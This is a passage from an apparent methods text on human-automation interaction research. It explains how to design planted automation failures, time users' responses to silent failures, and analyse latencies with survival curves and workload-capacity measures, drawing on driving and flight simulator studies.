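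Two versions of an aid can make the same number of errors and still give users different experiences. Sanchez's system was right on 95.4 per cent of the 240 events, but most of those events had no deer and no alarm. The miss-prone version gave one false alarm and failed to announce 10 of 60 deer, or one in six. A user who counts deer rather than 15-second intervals would be unlikely to consider it 95 per cent reliable. Researchers should therefore report how many real events the aid missed and how many of its alerts were false, as well as its overall accuracy.

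### What counts as a failure of the aid

The usual planted error is a function that stops working for no apparent reason. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue that researchers have defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly, which makes it unclear what kinds of failure can test a theory of human performance. The narrow definition includes only failures of the automation itself, and they review three aviation events that don't fit it. But a definition that includes any behaviour that surprises the user covers so many different events that it explains little.

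They propose sorting failures by mechanism instead. In an elementary failure, part of the automation itself breaks, as when Ben's alarm software crashes. In a systemic failure, the automation may be working as designed but receive bad data or interact badly with another system. The sensor might be stuck at a normal reading, so the alarm reports no problem even when the true value is abnormal. In a breakdown of human-automation interaction, the design misleads the user. The alarm might switch to a maintenance mode without showing this on the screen.

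A late response to a systemic failure indicates reliance only if the user had access to some independent evidence. If the gauge on the wall gets its reading from the same stuck sensor, Anna could check it every five seconds and still see a normal pressure, so her latency would be as long as Ben's.

The published replies were divided. Van Paassen (2024) offers four different categories and argues that operators care mainly about function, so they see any loss of support or erroneous behaviour as a failure of the automation. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, emphasizes whether the interface shows the crew what the automation is doing, what its limits are and whether its data are valid. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, questions how useful the concept remains as the boundaries of the system expand, and defends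 using several definitions side by side.

Kanaan and Donmez checked the complaint against research on driving and found little variety in the types of failure studied. The most common type, found in 82 studies, was unexpected or hidden modes of operation, rather than the sudden loss of function that Skraaning and Jamieson had led them to expect. Only two studies involved systemic failures.

Skraaning and Jamieson are right that a detection rate from one mechanism may not apply to another. But nobody has shown that people respond differently to each of Skraaning and Jamieson's categories, and two mechanisms that look identical on the screen may well produce the same behaviour. Until there is such evidence, a study should describe both the cause of the planted error and what the user could see of it. What the user could see is more important for deciding whether a late response reflects reliance.

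### What users are told

Instructions can determine whether an aid's first failure surprises participants. Wickens and Xu thought the size of the first-failure effect would depend largely on what people had heard about the aid beforehand. Researchers can say nothing about errors, say that the aid is imperfect, or give its actual error rate, and their choice somewhat changes what the experiment measures.

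If researchers say nothing about the aid's reliability, the failure surprises participants more, but they fill the gap with their own assumptions. Some may believe that the aid is perfect, while others will suspect that an experiment about automation must contain a trick. Giving the error rate reduces this variation and makes it easier to judge later whether participants checked a sensible amount, but they may then respond to the number instead of to their experience. Sanchez recounts two studies by Dixon and Wickens that illustrate the effect of such information. In the first, participants underestimated the aid's reliability. In the second, participants' trust ratings came fairly close to the aid's actual reliability after researchers told them its range of reliability and its tendency towards one type of error.

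A general warning is often the best compromise. Sanchez told participants that the system was "very reliable, but not perfect" and gave a standard reply to anyone who asked how often it would be wrong or which error was more likely. The training session, however, included one miss and one false alarm among ten events with a deer or an alarm. These errors made the task clear, but they also meant that participants had already seen the system fail before the main session. A study of the first failure should explain errors in a separate demonstration or leave them out of the practice.

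In the 1992 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on tracking and fuel management because the monitoring task would be automated. They also told them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. The first instruction may have lowered detection rates overall, but it can't explain the difference in detection between the constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups, because both received the same instructions.

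A researcher can separate the effect of what people are told about an aid from the effect of using it by giving everyone the same aid and varying only the description. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) set out to study expected reliability this way in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, using an air traffic control simulation with one failure to detect.

Warnings don't necessarily increase every kind of checking. In *Check the box!*, a study of AI-supported personnel selection, people who had learned that the system could make errors spent an average of 74 seconds on detailed pages at the second level of information, compared with 48 seconds in a control group. But they spent only 121 seconds on the rest of that level, compared with 234 in the control group. Times varied so much between people that the increase on the detailed pages could be due to chance. A researcher who recorded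 only one of these times might have concluded that the warning made people more careful or less careful, depending on which one it was.

### Consent and debriefing

Concealing when an error will come is easier to justify than lying about whether there will be any. A consent form can truthfully say that the aid may make mistakes and that the researchers will explain the full purpose of the study afterwards. The error will still be mostly unexpected if the session is long and errors are rare. Telling participants that the aid is always right when the script contains an error is deception, which needs a stronger reason and normally the explicit approval of an ethics committee. A field study also needs someone who can step in before any harm occurs, because a planted error that would be harmless in a simulator could flood a street if it happened in a working pump station.

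Before revealing the planted error, the researcher should ask participants what they noticed and whether they had expected the aid to fail, because they can't reliably report their earlier suspicions once they know the answer. The researcher should then explain which outputs were wrong and why the timing was secret, and let participants withdraw their data. If the advice concerned something participants might use later, such as a medical fact, the researcher should give them the correct version. The researcher can also tell them, if it is true, that missing the error was a common result of the design and not a personal failing. Participants should be asked not to discuss the error with people who have yet to take part, because knowing about it in advance can ruin a study that depends on a single surprise.

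### Checking that people can detect the errors unaided

Researchers should measure the unaided baseline separately for each planted error, since an average can hide one that almost nobody could have caught. *Understanding human management of automation errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2013) divides error handling into detecting, understanding and correcting the error. A pilot test should cover all three, because the latency runs until the user takes corrective action. If unaided people see the pressure drop immediately but need a minute to find the right valve, that minute of latency does not reflect reliance.

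The pilot test has two parts. In the first, participants only monitor, which tests whether the error is visible at all. The monitoring-only condition in the 1993 experiments served this purpose, and its high detection rates make it unlikely that the failures were too hard to see. In the second, participants monitor without the aid while also doing the other tasks. Their performance is the unaided baseline, which shows how quickly people with the same workload respond.

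Small pilot tests give only a rough estimate of how often people detect an error. If all 20 people in a test detect it, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86 per cent, by the same calculation as for 20 correct events from an aid. That is good enough for a study that expects half its participants to miss the failure, but not for one that expects a difference of ten percentage points.

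The baseline has to match the aided condition in practice and timing. In the mine-detection study, participants completed two blocks of 50 trials without the aid so that the researchers could see how much novices improved with time alone. In the 1992 experiment, both groups had similarly high detection rates when they monitored by hand, which rules out a difference in initial ability. But a person who monitors by hand deals with all 16 malfunctions in a block, while a user of the more reliable aid deals with two, and frequent events may keep people alert. For the fairest comparison, researchers can therefore use only the malfunctions that the aid would have missed, at the same points in the session, and acknowledge that the unaided group had more to do in between.

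## Timing the response to a silent failure

The measured response time to a silent failure depends on when the clock starts. Suppose Ben and Anna are each monitoring a pump when their alarm software crashes at 11:40. The pressure leaves its safe range at noon, and each pump will burn out at 12:06 unless it is shut down. Ben shuts his down at 12:04, which is 24 minutes after the crash, four minutes after the gauge first shows a problem and two minutes before the damage. Anna acts ten seconds after noon. Ben's response time is only 19 per cent longer than Anna's if measured from the crash, but 24 times as long if measured from noon.

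### When the clock starts and stops

Measurement of reliance should start at noon, because nobody could have found the problem at 11:50 by looking at the gauge. If the crash had also turned off a status light on the screen, the clock should start at 11:40, since a user who checked the light would have known. Researchers need to define the starting point before they collect data. They can use a physical limit, such as the needle crossing a red line, or the earliest point at which people whose only task is monitoring can tell that something is wrong.

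The time left before harm is worth recording too, because people often respond more slowly when they have longer. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, had drivers supervise a simulated car on a bend. Partway through each 15-second trial, the researchers added a constant error to the car's steering, so that it drifted towards the edge of the road, quickly in some trials and slowly in others. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. For each trial, the researchers calculated how soon the car would reach the edge if the driver did nothing, both at the failure and at the takeover:

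latency = time to the edge at the failure − time to the edge at the takeover

Average latency grew by about 0.64 seconds for every extra second drivers had to respond. In the researchers' regression, drivers responded after about 1.3 seconds when they had 2.5 seconds, and after about 2.7 seconds when they had 4.7. They still had more time left after responding to the gentler failures, 2.0 seconds instead of 1.2, but judged by latency alone they would have looked less careful. Latencies can therefore be compared fairly only between events that allow the same time to respond.

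The end of the interval also needs a rule. A paddle press has a clear time, but a brake pedal requires a threshold, and a steering correction is harder to identify because the wheel moves slightly all the time. The interval ends at the first corrective response. A glance at the gauge or a hand on the valve is worth recording, but in a separate column.

Some people act before the failure happens. Mole and colleagues removed the 2.5 per cent of trials in which drivers took over early, since those drivers can't have been responding to the failure. If early takeovers are common in only one condition, researchers should report them, because they suggest that people in that condition were suspicious of the aid.

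### What happens in between

The interval between the first visible sign and the correction contains several stages, and reliance should not affect them all equally.

| Stage | What Ben does | What reliance should do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | Turns to the gauge | Lengthen it, because his looks are further apart |
| Noticing | Sees that the reading is low | Lengthen it slightly, if he expects a normal reading |
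| Verifying | Makes sure the gauge is not at fault | Lengthen it, if he believes the silent alarm over the gauge |
| Deciding | Chooses whether to intervene, and how | Lengthen it, if he waits for the aid to act |
| Acting | Shuts the pump down | Little, unless he has lost practice |

Looking is the stage most closely tied to reliance in the sense of not checking, but a long total latency doesn't show that the delay occurred at this stage. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews research on operators who lose track of what a highly automated system is doing. These operators may take longer to detect a failure, decide whether to intervene, and find the right course of action. Two users who check equally often can therefore have different latencies if one has lost track of the system. Eye tracking can separate the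 looking stage from the rest, as in a later worked example.

### A model of regular looks

For a user who looks at the gauge every T seconds, the average wait from the start of a lasting failure to the next look is T/2, as the first section showed. Verification and action add their own time:

average latency = T/2 + verification time + action time

Suppose verification takes two seconds and action takes one. A user who looks every 4 seconds has an average latency of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 seconds, and a user who looks every 20 seconds has an average latency of 10 + 2 + 1 = 13 seconds.

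Individual latencies vary around those averages, from 3 to 7 seconds for the first user and from 3 to 23 seconds for the second, with every value in each range equally likely. One in five of the second user's responses will fall within the first user's range, so a researcher needs many responses, or many people, to tell the two habits apart.

The model changes if the failure ends on its own. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, a malfunction that nobody corrected disappeared after ten seconds. Someone who looked every 20 seconds would look during only half of these malfunctions, and the other half would have no latency to record. The next section covers people who never respond.

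Uneven looking also lengthens the wait. Suppose a user's looks are alternately 4 and 36 seconds apart. The average gap is still 20 seconds, but a failure is nine times as likely to begin in a long gap as in a short one. The average wait is therefore 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.4 seconds, where evenly spaced looks would give 10. In general, it is:

average wait = average of the squared gaps ÷ (2 × average gap)

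Ben might check the gauge twice whenever he finishes a report and then ignore it until he finishes the next one. He would find failures later than a colleague who spread the same number of looks evenly through the morning. Counting looks per hour would not show this difference, but measuring latency would.

### Subtracting the unaided latency

Comparing latencies with the unaided baseline gives a measure of the delay that comes with the aid:

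reliance cost = average aided latency − average unaided latency on matched events

Events are matched if they involve the same fault, equally visible, at the same point in the session and alongside the same other work. If unaided operators look every 4 seconds and aided operators every 20, and both take 3 seconds to verify and act, their average response times are 5 and 13 seconds, so reliance adds 13 − 5 = 8 seconds. The 3 seconds cancel out, so a stiff valve that delays everyone equally won't be mistaken for reliance. They cancel only if the aid doesn't change how long operators take to verify and act, which the table above gives some reason to doubt.

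Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019) made this kind of comparison in a driving simulator in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* Forty-nine drivers followed a white van on two drives of about 25 minutes. In the first drive, ordinary cruise control held the car at 100 km/h, and the driver had to brake whenever the van slowed. In the second, they had adaptive cruise control, which also keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead and normally braked for them. The van braked six times in each drive, and in the second drive the adaptive system did nothing on the third and sixth occasions. The van braked equally hard at the corresponding points in the first drive, which gave a baseline for each driver. The researchers timed responses from when the van began to slow, which was also when a working system would have begun to react.

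Drivers braked significantly later when the adaptive system failed than they did with ordinary cruise control. Everyone drove with ordinary cruise control first, because the researchers didn't want the failures to affect the baseline. As a result, tiredness may have lengthened the delay in the second drive, or practice may have shortened it. The baseline wasn't fully manual either, since cruise control was already holding the speed, so the comparison shows only the effect of handing over braking, rather than all speed control.

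### Silent failures that drivers were expecting

In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns after silent automation*, Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) examined how a non-driving-related task (NDRT) affects the response to a silent failure. Thirty drivers each completed two automated motorway drives of about 12 minutes in a moving simulator. In both drives, they read aloud words on roadside signs, which kept them looking at the road. In one drive, they also had to find and touch the upward-pointing arrow in a grid of 16 on a touchscreen. A new grid appeared after each answer, and a score to beat encouraged them to work fast. This design partly resembles Ben's morning, because the arrows were a second job that took the eyes away. But no drive had people steering for themselves throughout, so the experiment measured the effect of the arrows and not the effect of relying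 on automation.

The automation switched itself off six times per drive, three times on curves and three times on straight road. There was no warning, but the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees and the dashboard display stopped showing that the automation was engaged. The response time ran from that moment to the start of the first steering movement that clearly changed the car's course. An analyst marked that point by examining each record of steering, sideways acceleration and lane position. This method ignores small twitches of the wheel, but it depends on judgement, so analysts should not know which condition a record comes from.

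Drivers responded to all 360 failures. Their average response times in the two conditions were 1.49 and 2.18 seconds. In the results section, the researchers give the shorter time for the drive with the arrows, but in the same sentence and in the abstract they write that the arrows made drivers slower, so they appear to have swapped the figures. If so, the arrows added about 0.7 seconds. The centre of the car crossed into another lane after 35 failures with the arrows and after 15 without them.

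The glance patterns fit the idea that the delay came from where drivers were looking. In the ten seconds before a failure, drivers with the arrows made 50 per cent of their fixations on the centre console (where the touchscreen was), 34 per cent on the road and 9 per cent on the dashboard display. Without the arrows, about 75 per cent were on the road and 19 per cent on the display. In the first two seconds after a failure, the road's share rose to 54 per cent with the arrows and fell to 64 per cent without them, because drivers who were already watching the road now looked down to check the display. In those two seconds, each look at the road lasted 1.0 seconds on average with the arrows and 1.7 without. Drivers with the arrows also switched between areas more often throughout, and their switching patterns varied more from driver to driver. The regular-look model requires the time between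 looks at the road, which can't be worked out from these shares.

Drivers took 1.52 seconds to respond on curves and 2.41 seconds on straight road. A car that stops steering heads visibly off course on a curve but stays roughly on course on a straight. Some of the extra time on straights therefore passed before drivers could see much drift, and measuring from the moment the car had drifted a set distance would have shown a smaller difference. Drivers still responded too late more often on curves, where 32 of the 50 lane crossings happened.

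These response times are probably shorter than they would be on a real road. The researchers had told drivers that the automation would fail without warning, and failures came every one to three minutes. Louw and colleagues point out that drivers on a real road may not expect a failure and may wait to see whether the automation is really malfunctioning. But they add that real danger might make people more alert than a simulator does.

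### Later braking with fewer collisions

A positive reliance cost doesn't necessarily mean that the aid made things worse. In *Driver Distraction and Reliance*, Seppelt, Lees and Lee had 16 drivers at the University of Iowa complete two 18-minute simulator drives, one with adaptive cruise control available and one without. Throughout both, the drivers listened to messages about restaurants and answered questions about them. In heavy traffic, the vehicle ahead sometimes braked harder than the system could, because the system used at most a third of the car's braking power. In rain, the system's sensors cut out, for longer and more often as the rain got heavier. Seppelt and colleagues timed responses from when the vehicle ahead began to slow until the driver had pressed the brake pedal through more than 5 per cent of its range.

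In traffic, drivers took 3.22 seconds to brake with the system engaged and 2.13 seconds in the drive without it. Reliance on the system therefore delayed braking by 1.09 seconds, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051). But drivers had no collisions with the system engaged, compared with eight without it. The system was already braking, so they had more time to respond. When they braked, they were 7.4 seconds from a collision on average, compared with 4.4 seconds without the system.

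In rain, drivers took 5.48 seconds to respond with the system engaged and 8.42 seconds without it, so the measured slowdown from reliance was negative, though the difference was not significant. The vehicle ahead slowed gradually in these periods, over about 12 seconds each time, and timing began at its first slight loss of speed. During much of an eight-second response time, a careful driver therefore had no need to brake. Starting the timing when the gap fell below a fixed limit would have produced shorter times and might have changed which condition looked slower.

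Another weakness of the comparison is that drivers could switch the system off, and they did so more readily in rain. The times with the system engaged therefore come only from moments when drivers had chosen to keep it on, presumably because they thought it was working well enough. It is fairer to compare whole drives with and without the system available. In traffic, there was one collision with the system available and eight without it, so the benefit remains. In rain, there were four with it available and three without it, so the benefit disappears.

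### Other reasons for a slow response

Ben may have been slow for reasons that have little to do with how often he checks. Researchers can test several of these reasons, but each needs its own control.

An operator may also respond slowly because of low skill. Low skill slows a person with or without the aid, so comparing the same person's aided and unaided latencies removes most of this difference. Researchers need several latencies from each person to draw conclusions about individuals. Mole and colleagues estimated that about 61 per cent of the variability in how much time drivers had left at takeover came from variation within each driver's responses, and about 35 per cent from differences between drivers. Skill can also fade after months of leaving the work to an aid. To test for that, a researcher can announce that the alarm is switched off, let the pressure drop and time the response.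 A person who is still slow when they know they must watch the gauge has a problem with noticing, verifying or acting, and would need practice more than a reminder to check.

High workload is harder to rule out, since it can slow people directly and also give them a reason to rely on the aid. Giving the unaided group the same extra work shows how much delay the work causes by itself. Suppose writing reports raises latency from 5 to 7 seconds without the alarm and from 6 to 14 seconds with it. Two seconds of the increase would have happened anyway, and the other six depend on having the alarm. The delay also depends on the type of extra work. In an experiment by Mole and colleagues, listening for target letters and counting them delayed drivers' takeover by only about 0.1 seconds, far less than the arrows did in the experiment by Louw and colleagues. The letter task required attention but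 left drivers' eyes free. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the small effect of listening is consistent with most of the delay coming from looking away.

Fatigue builds up over a session whether or not people rely on the aid. In a two-hour simulation, 131 students supervised four drones while automation recommended answers to two image tasks. The recommendations were right 87 per cent of the time for one group and 60 per cent for the other. On the harder task, telling enemy tanks from friendly ones, accuracy with the less reliable automation was fairly stable for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. On both tasks, people also left more images unopened after the first 45 minutes. Their agreement with the automation on the tank task declined over time, although tired people might be expected to rely on it more. A slow response to a silent failure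 90 minutes into that session might therefore have reflected tiredness in someone who was deferring to the automation less than before.

That simulation had no unaided group and scored accuracy instead of latency, so it can't show how much tiredness adds to response time. To measure this, researchers can randomly assign people with and without the aid to an early or a late failure. If latency rises equally with and without the aid, the aid isn't responsible for the rise. The recovery at the end may have come from a final effort, since participants could follow the drones' progress on a map and see the end approaching. A failure in the last few minutes would then catch people when they are unusually alert.

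People's attention can also drift without tiredness or competing work. Gouraud and colleagues cite studies in which people spent between 24 and 60 per cent of their time thinking about something other than the task. In one simulator study they describe, pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they had no interaction with the system. Gouraud and colleagues consider it unsettled whether complacency leads to mind wandering or the other way round. Researchers can occasionally interrupt people to ask what they were thinking about, but they shouldn't do so shortly before a planted failure, because the interruption may also prompt people to look at the gauge.

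Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tried to separate low alertness from misplaced expectations mathematically. In their models, a driver builds up evidence for braking as the van ahead appears to grow:

rate of build-up = k × (actual looming − expected looming) − m + random noise

Looming is how fast the van's image expands relative to its size, which is roughly one divided by the time to collision. The constant k sets how strongly the driver reacts to looming, m covers all other evidence for and against braking, and the driver brakes when the total reaches 1. One model assumes that drivers with adaptive cruise control expect as much looming as a working system would allow, so they react only to the excess. The other assumes that monitoring the system makes drivers less alert, which lowers k.

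The best-fitting k was 4.8 with ordinary cruise control, but the low-alertness model needed a k of 1.6 to match the responses when the adaptive system failed. If the van brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared and the noise is left out, these values imply that drivers brake after about 2.8 and 4.5 seconds respectively. The low-alertness model fitted the data somewhat better than the expectation model by a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, and it came closer to the wide spread of the drivers' responses. However, it also predicted a clearly shorter delay when the van braked harder, which the experiment did not confirm. The expectation model predicted the average delay quite well with every constant unchanged from the first drive. These results do not rule out either explanation.

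Everyone responds more slowly to a failure that is harder to notice. In the same experiment, drivers using either kind of cruise control braked later when the van slowed more gently. Matching the events controls for this as long as both groups see the same thing, but an aid can change what its users see. If Ben's screen still displays "pressure normal" while the gauge reads low, he has to resolve a contradiction that an operator without the software doesn't face. Researchers can check for this by adding a group that sees the same screen but knows that the software is disconnected.

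Surprise explains why first responses are often the slowest. In the experiment by Louw and colleagues, average latency fell from 2.21 seconds at the first failure to 1.71 at the second and 1.57 at the third. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found a similar drop between the first and second failures of the adaptive system, but no significant change between the corresponding events under ordinary cruise control. By then, the van had braked many times, so its braking was no longer a surprise. The first failure probably changed the driver's expectation that the car would deal with the braking. Because that expectation is part of reliance, controlling for it would be a mistake. Researchers should instead control for surprise at the event itself, by making pressure drops as rare for the unaided group as silent failures are for the aided one, and by comparing the two groups' first responses.

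Finally, someone may see the problem and wait. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues describe three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Louw and colleagues report that over a quarter of the drivers crashed into a stationary car or a garbage bag while looking at it, despite detailed instructions about what the system could not do. Some of the drivers behind the white van also seem to have been watching it and waiting for their own car to brake. When Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues asked what had first alerted drivers to the failure, 27 of the 49 said that the system had not handled the situation as they expected, for example because the car had not slowed down. Looking more often would help Ben, but it would not help a driver who is already watching the road.

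Researchers can distinguish users who notice an error but wait to act from users who aren't looking by recording when they first look at the evidence, or by asking them to press a button as soon as they notice anything odd, whether or not they intervene. The button may make people more watchful, so some participants should do the task without it. Shortening the time before harm is a less reliable test. If people respond sooner when they have less time, they may have been waiting in the slower events, or they may have seen the fault sooner because faster faults are easier to see.

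## Analysing latencies, missed failures and gradual declines

Some users never respond to a silent failure during the observation window, so they have no latency to average. Leaving them out can make a less watchful group look faster. Suppose two groups of ten operators face the same pressure drop, and the window closes after 30 seconds. In group A, six people respond, at 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 12 seconds, and four never do. In group B, everyone responds, at 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 and 20 seconds.

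| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who responded | 60% | 100% |
| Mean of those who responded | 7.2 s | 12.8 s |
| Median of the whole group | 10.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Mean restricted to 30 seconds | 16.3 s | 12.8 s |

The first mean makes group A look more than five seconds faster, although four of its ten operators never corrected the problem. Those four latencies are censored, meaning they are known only to exceed 30 seconds. The restricted mean counts each of them as exactly 30 seconds, so it gives the average time the failure went uncorrected within the window. Finding the median only requires ranking the latencies, so it can be calculated as long as more than half the group responds.

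The bias can be severe when the window is short. In the model of regular looks, a user who looks every 4 seconds has an average latency of 5 seconds, and one who looks every 20 seconds has an average latency of 13, including three seconds to verify and act. If faults clear themselves after ten seconds, the second user responds in time only when the next look comes within seven seconds, which happens for 35 per cent of faults. The recorded means would then be 5 and 6.5 seconds, so most of the difference between the users would be lost. Malfunctions also cleared after ten seconds in the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, which may be why the groups with constant and variable reliability had similar reaction times but very different detection rates.

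### Survival curves

A survival curve shows the share of people who have not yet responded at each moment. The name comes from medicine, where the curve shows the share of patients still alive. Group A's curve stays at 100 per cent for four seconds, falls to 40 per cent by 12 seconds and remains there. Group B's curve stays at 100 per cent for eight seconds and reaches zero at 20 seconds. The curves meet at 13 seconds, when 40 per cent of each group has not yet responded.

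The restricted mean is the area under the curve up to the end of the window. For group A, multiplying each stretch of time by the share still to respond gives:

4 × 1 + 1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.5 + 18 × 0.4 = 16.3 seconds

The last term contributes 7.2 seconds, all from the four people who never responded. The result therefore depends heavily on when the window closes. With any window shorter than about 21 seconds, group A would have the lower restricted mean. Researchers should choose the window before they collect data, and base it on something that matters in the task, such as how long the pump can run at low pressure before it is damaged.

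The shape of the curve also partly shows how people were checking. If everyone looked every 20 seconds and took three seconds to verify and act, the curve would fall in a straight line from 100 per cent at 3 seconds to zero at 23. Group A's curve falls early and then goes flat, as it would if six people were watching the gauge and four had stopped. But ten people are too few to be sure. If both groups were equally watchful and four of the 20 people happened not to respond, all four would be in the same group about 9 per cent of the time.

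Counting non-responders is harder when researchers lose track of people at different times. Suppose the recording of one of group A's four non-responders had stopped after 8 seconds. Dropping that person would discard eight seconds of data, and counting them as a non-responder would assume that they would not have responded later. The Kaplan–Meier method includes each person for as long as researchers observed them. At every response, it multiplies the curve by the share of people still under observation who did not respond. Six people had not responded by 8 seconds, and losing one leaves five. When one of those five responds at 9 seconds, the curve falls from 60 to 60 × 4/5 = 48 per cent. When one of the remaining four responds at 12 seconds, it falls to 48 × 3/4 = 36 per cent.

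This method assumes that the reason a participant is lost is unrelated to how soon they would have responded. A disk error meets that condition, but a crash in a driving simulator doesn't. If a driver hits the car ahead after six seconds without braking, treating them as lost assumes that they would eventually have braked like everyone else. It is safer to count the driver as not having responded in time and to report the number of crashes separately.

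Standard tests for comparing survival curves work best when one group is consistently faster. They compare the hazard, which is the rate at which people who have not yet responded do so at a given moment. Cox regression, the most common model, summarises the comparison as a single hazard ratio that is constant over time. But group A responds at a higher rate at first, and then nobody in it responds after 12 seconds, while the remaining five people in group B all do, so one ratio would describe neither period well. When curves cross like this, reporting the share who responded and the difference in restricted means, each with a confidence interval, is more informative.

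A group's hazard can fall over time even if each person's checking habits stay the same, so a falling hazard does not show that people are giving up. If half the group looks at the gauge often and half rarely, those who look often respond first, leaving mostly people who rarely look.

### Several failures per person

When each person faces several failures, the people who miss the most contribute the fewest latencies. Suppose Anna and Ben each face eight failures with a 60-second window. Anna responds to all eight, after 10 seconds on average. Ben responds to two, after 20 seconds on average, and misses six. The mean of all ten recorded latencies is 12 seconds, which is close to Anna's mean because eight of the ten are hers. Averaging Anna's and Ben's means gives 15 seconds but still ignores Ben's misses. Counting each miss as 60 seconds gives Ben a restricted mean of 50 seconds and raises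 the average of their two means to 30 seconds.

The analysis also has to account for similarity among each person's responses. A mixed-effects model does this by giving each person their own baseline, called a random intercept. The equivalent in a survival model is a frailty term, which lets some people respond faster or slower than others at every failure. A simpler option is to resample whole people, keeping each person's responses together, and measure how much the result varies between samples. Resampling individual responses would treat Anna's eight latencies as if they came from eight people.

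The model should also include the order of the failures, because the first may surprise people more than later ones. A frailty term can't account for this, because it adjusts for each person's speed by the same amount at every failure.

### Fast responses that are wrong

Latency measures how soon someone acts, even if they do the wrong thing. An operator might respond in five seconds by shutting down the wrong pump. If researchers stop the clock at any response, people who guess look watchful. Stopping it only at a correct response means that people who answer wrongly are left out of the average, along with those who never respond.

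Recording only response times can make an aid look like a handicap even when it improves accuracy. In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett had 56 students judge as quickly as possible whether a bar was short or long, on hundreds of trials with and without an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time. With the aid, the students were less efficient in their response times but better at telling the two kinds of bar apart.

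To keep both kinds of information, an analyst can plot the share of cases that people have answered correctly by each moment, and the share they have answered wrongly as a second curve. Suppose an aid gives wrong advice on 100 cases, and a group without the aid works through the same cases.

| | Correct by 5 s | Wrong by 5 s | Correct by 10 s | Wrong by 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With wrong advice | 50 | 40 | 55 | 45 |
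| Without the aid | 40 | 5 | 85 | 15 |

The group with the aid answers faster and has more correct answers after five seconds, but by ten seconds it has 30 fewer than the other group. Which group did better depends on how much time the real task allows.

Other researchers fit a model to response times and errors together. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, used a computational model to examine whether people looking for conflicts between aircraft treated an aid as an advisor or let it trigger their responses more directly. Errors were more common when the aid was wrong than when there was no aid. Accuracy alone can't show whether someone who made a wrong decision had weighed the bad advice or had let the aid trigger the response.

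### Workload capacity

When an aid gives advice partway through a decision, users may respond faster on average because they work on the problem as usual and sometimes receive the advice before they finish, or because they stop working and wait for it. Yamani and McCarley (2016), in *Workload Capacity*, argue that mean response times conflate the user's influence with the aid's. They propose measuring dependence on an aid with workload capacity, C(t), which compares whole distributions of response times.

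Researchers first used this measure to study how people process two signals at once. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and workload capacity*, for example, applies it to people who detect one or two targets. With a user and an aid in place of the two targets, the formula is:

C(t) = log S_team(t) ÷ log [S_user(t) × S_aid(t)]

S_user(t) is the share of unaided trials on which the user has not answered by time t. S_aid(t) is the share of trials on which the aid has not yet given its advice, and S_team(t) is the share of aided trials still without an answer. The product in the denominator is the share of aided trials that would still be unanswered if the user worked exactly as before, independently of the aid, and answered as soon as either finished. C(t) is 1 if this prediction is right, below 1 if the two together are slower than predicted, and above 1 if they are faster.

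The negative logarithm of a survival curve is the hazard accumulated so far. *Capacity and architecture of emotional face-ensemble coding* compares this accumulated hazard to energy and the hazard itself to power, so C(t) is the work completed with the aid divided by the work that the user and the aid would complete separately.

Suppose a user takes 3 seconds on average without the aid, and the aid's advice arrives after 1.5 seconds on average. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that accepting advice takes no time, and that each one's chance of finishing in the next moment stays the same however long it has been working.

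| What the user does | Mean response | C(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Works as before and gives whichever answer comes first | 1.0 s | 1 |
| Stops working and waits for the advice | 1.5 s | 0.67 |
| Waits for both answers and compares them | 3.5 s | Below 0.33 |

After one second, the unaided user has not answered on 71.7 per cent of trials, and the advice has not arrived on 51.3 per cent. If the user and the aid worked independently and the first answer counted, 0.717 × 0.513 = 36.8 per cent of aided trials would still have no answer. If the user waits for the advice instead, 51.3 per cent have no answer, and C(t) is log 0.513 ÷ log 0.368 = 0.67. It is a third below 1 because the user no longer contributes any answers. The mean response time would not show this, because it falls from 3 seconds to 1.5, which looks like a clear success for the aid.

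In Yamani and McCarley's experiment, people made quick decisions from uncertain evidence with and without an aid. The capacity measures indicated that the aid's diagnoses sped up people's responses, and that people did not change their own decision times in anticipation of the diagnoses, such as by waiting for them. *Assessment Function Analysis of Human-Automation Team Performance* reports that in a later experiment by the same researchers, people delayed their responses when the judgement was difficult.

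A C(t) of 1 still leaves open whether users check the advice. The user in the first row of the table works just as hard as before, but accepts the aid's answer without question whenever it arrives first. Yamani and McCarley therefore also calculated a second version, C_AND(t), for tasks in which both sources must finish before the answer comes. With F for the share of trials that have finished by time t, it is:

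C_AND(t) = log [F_user(t) × F_aid(t)] ÷ log F_team(t)

The user in the last row, who compares the two answers, scores 1 on this version. Researchers interpret a result by checking which prediction is closer to the data, but a user who switches between strategies may match neither.

Kneeland and colleagues avoid having to assume a strategy by comparing aided responses with the same person's unaided ones:

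C_STST(t) = log F_unaided(t) ÷ log F_aided(t)

STST stands for "single-target self-terminating", which means the user can stop after processing one source of information. If a person has answered 50 per cent of trials after 600 milliseconds without the aid and 60 per cent with it, the ratio is log 0.5 ÷ log 0.6 = 1.36. The STST version is easier to interpret but less informative, because the formula omits the aid's speed. It shows whether the aid changed how fast people answered, but can't separate the user's contribution from the aid's.

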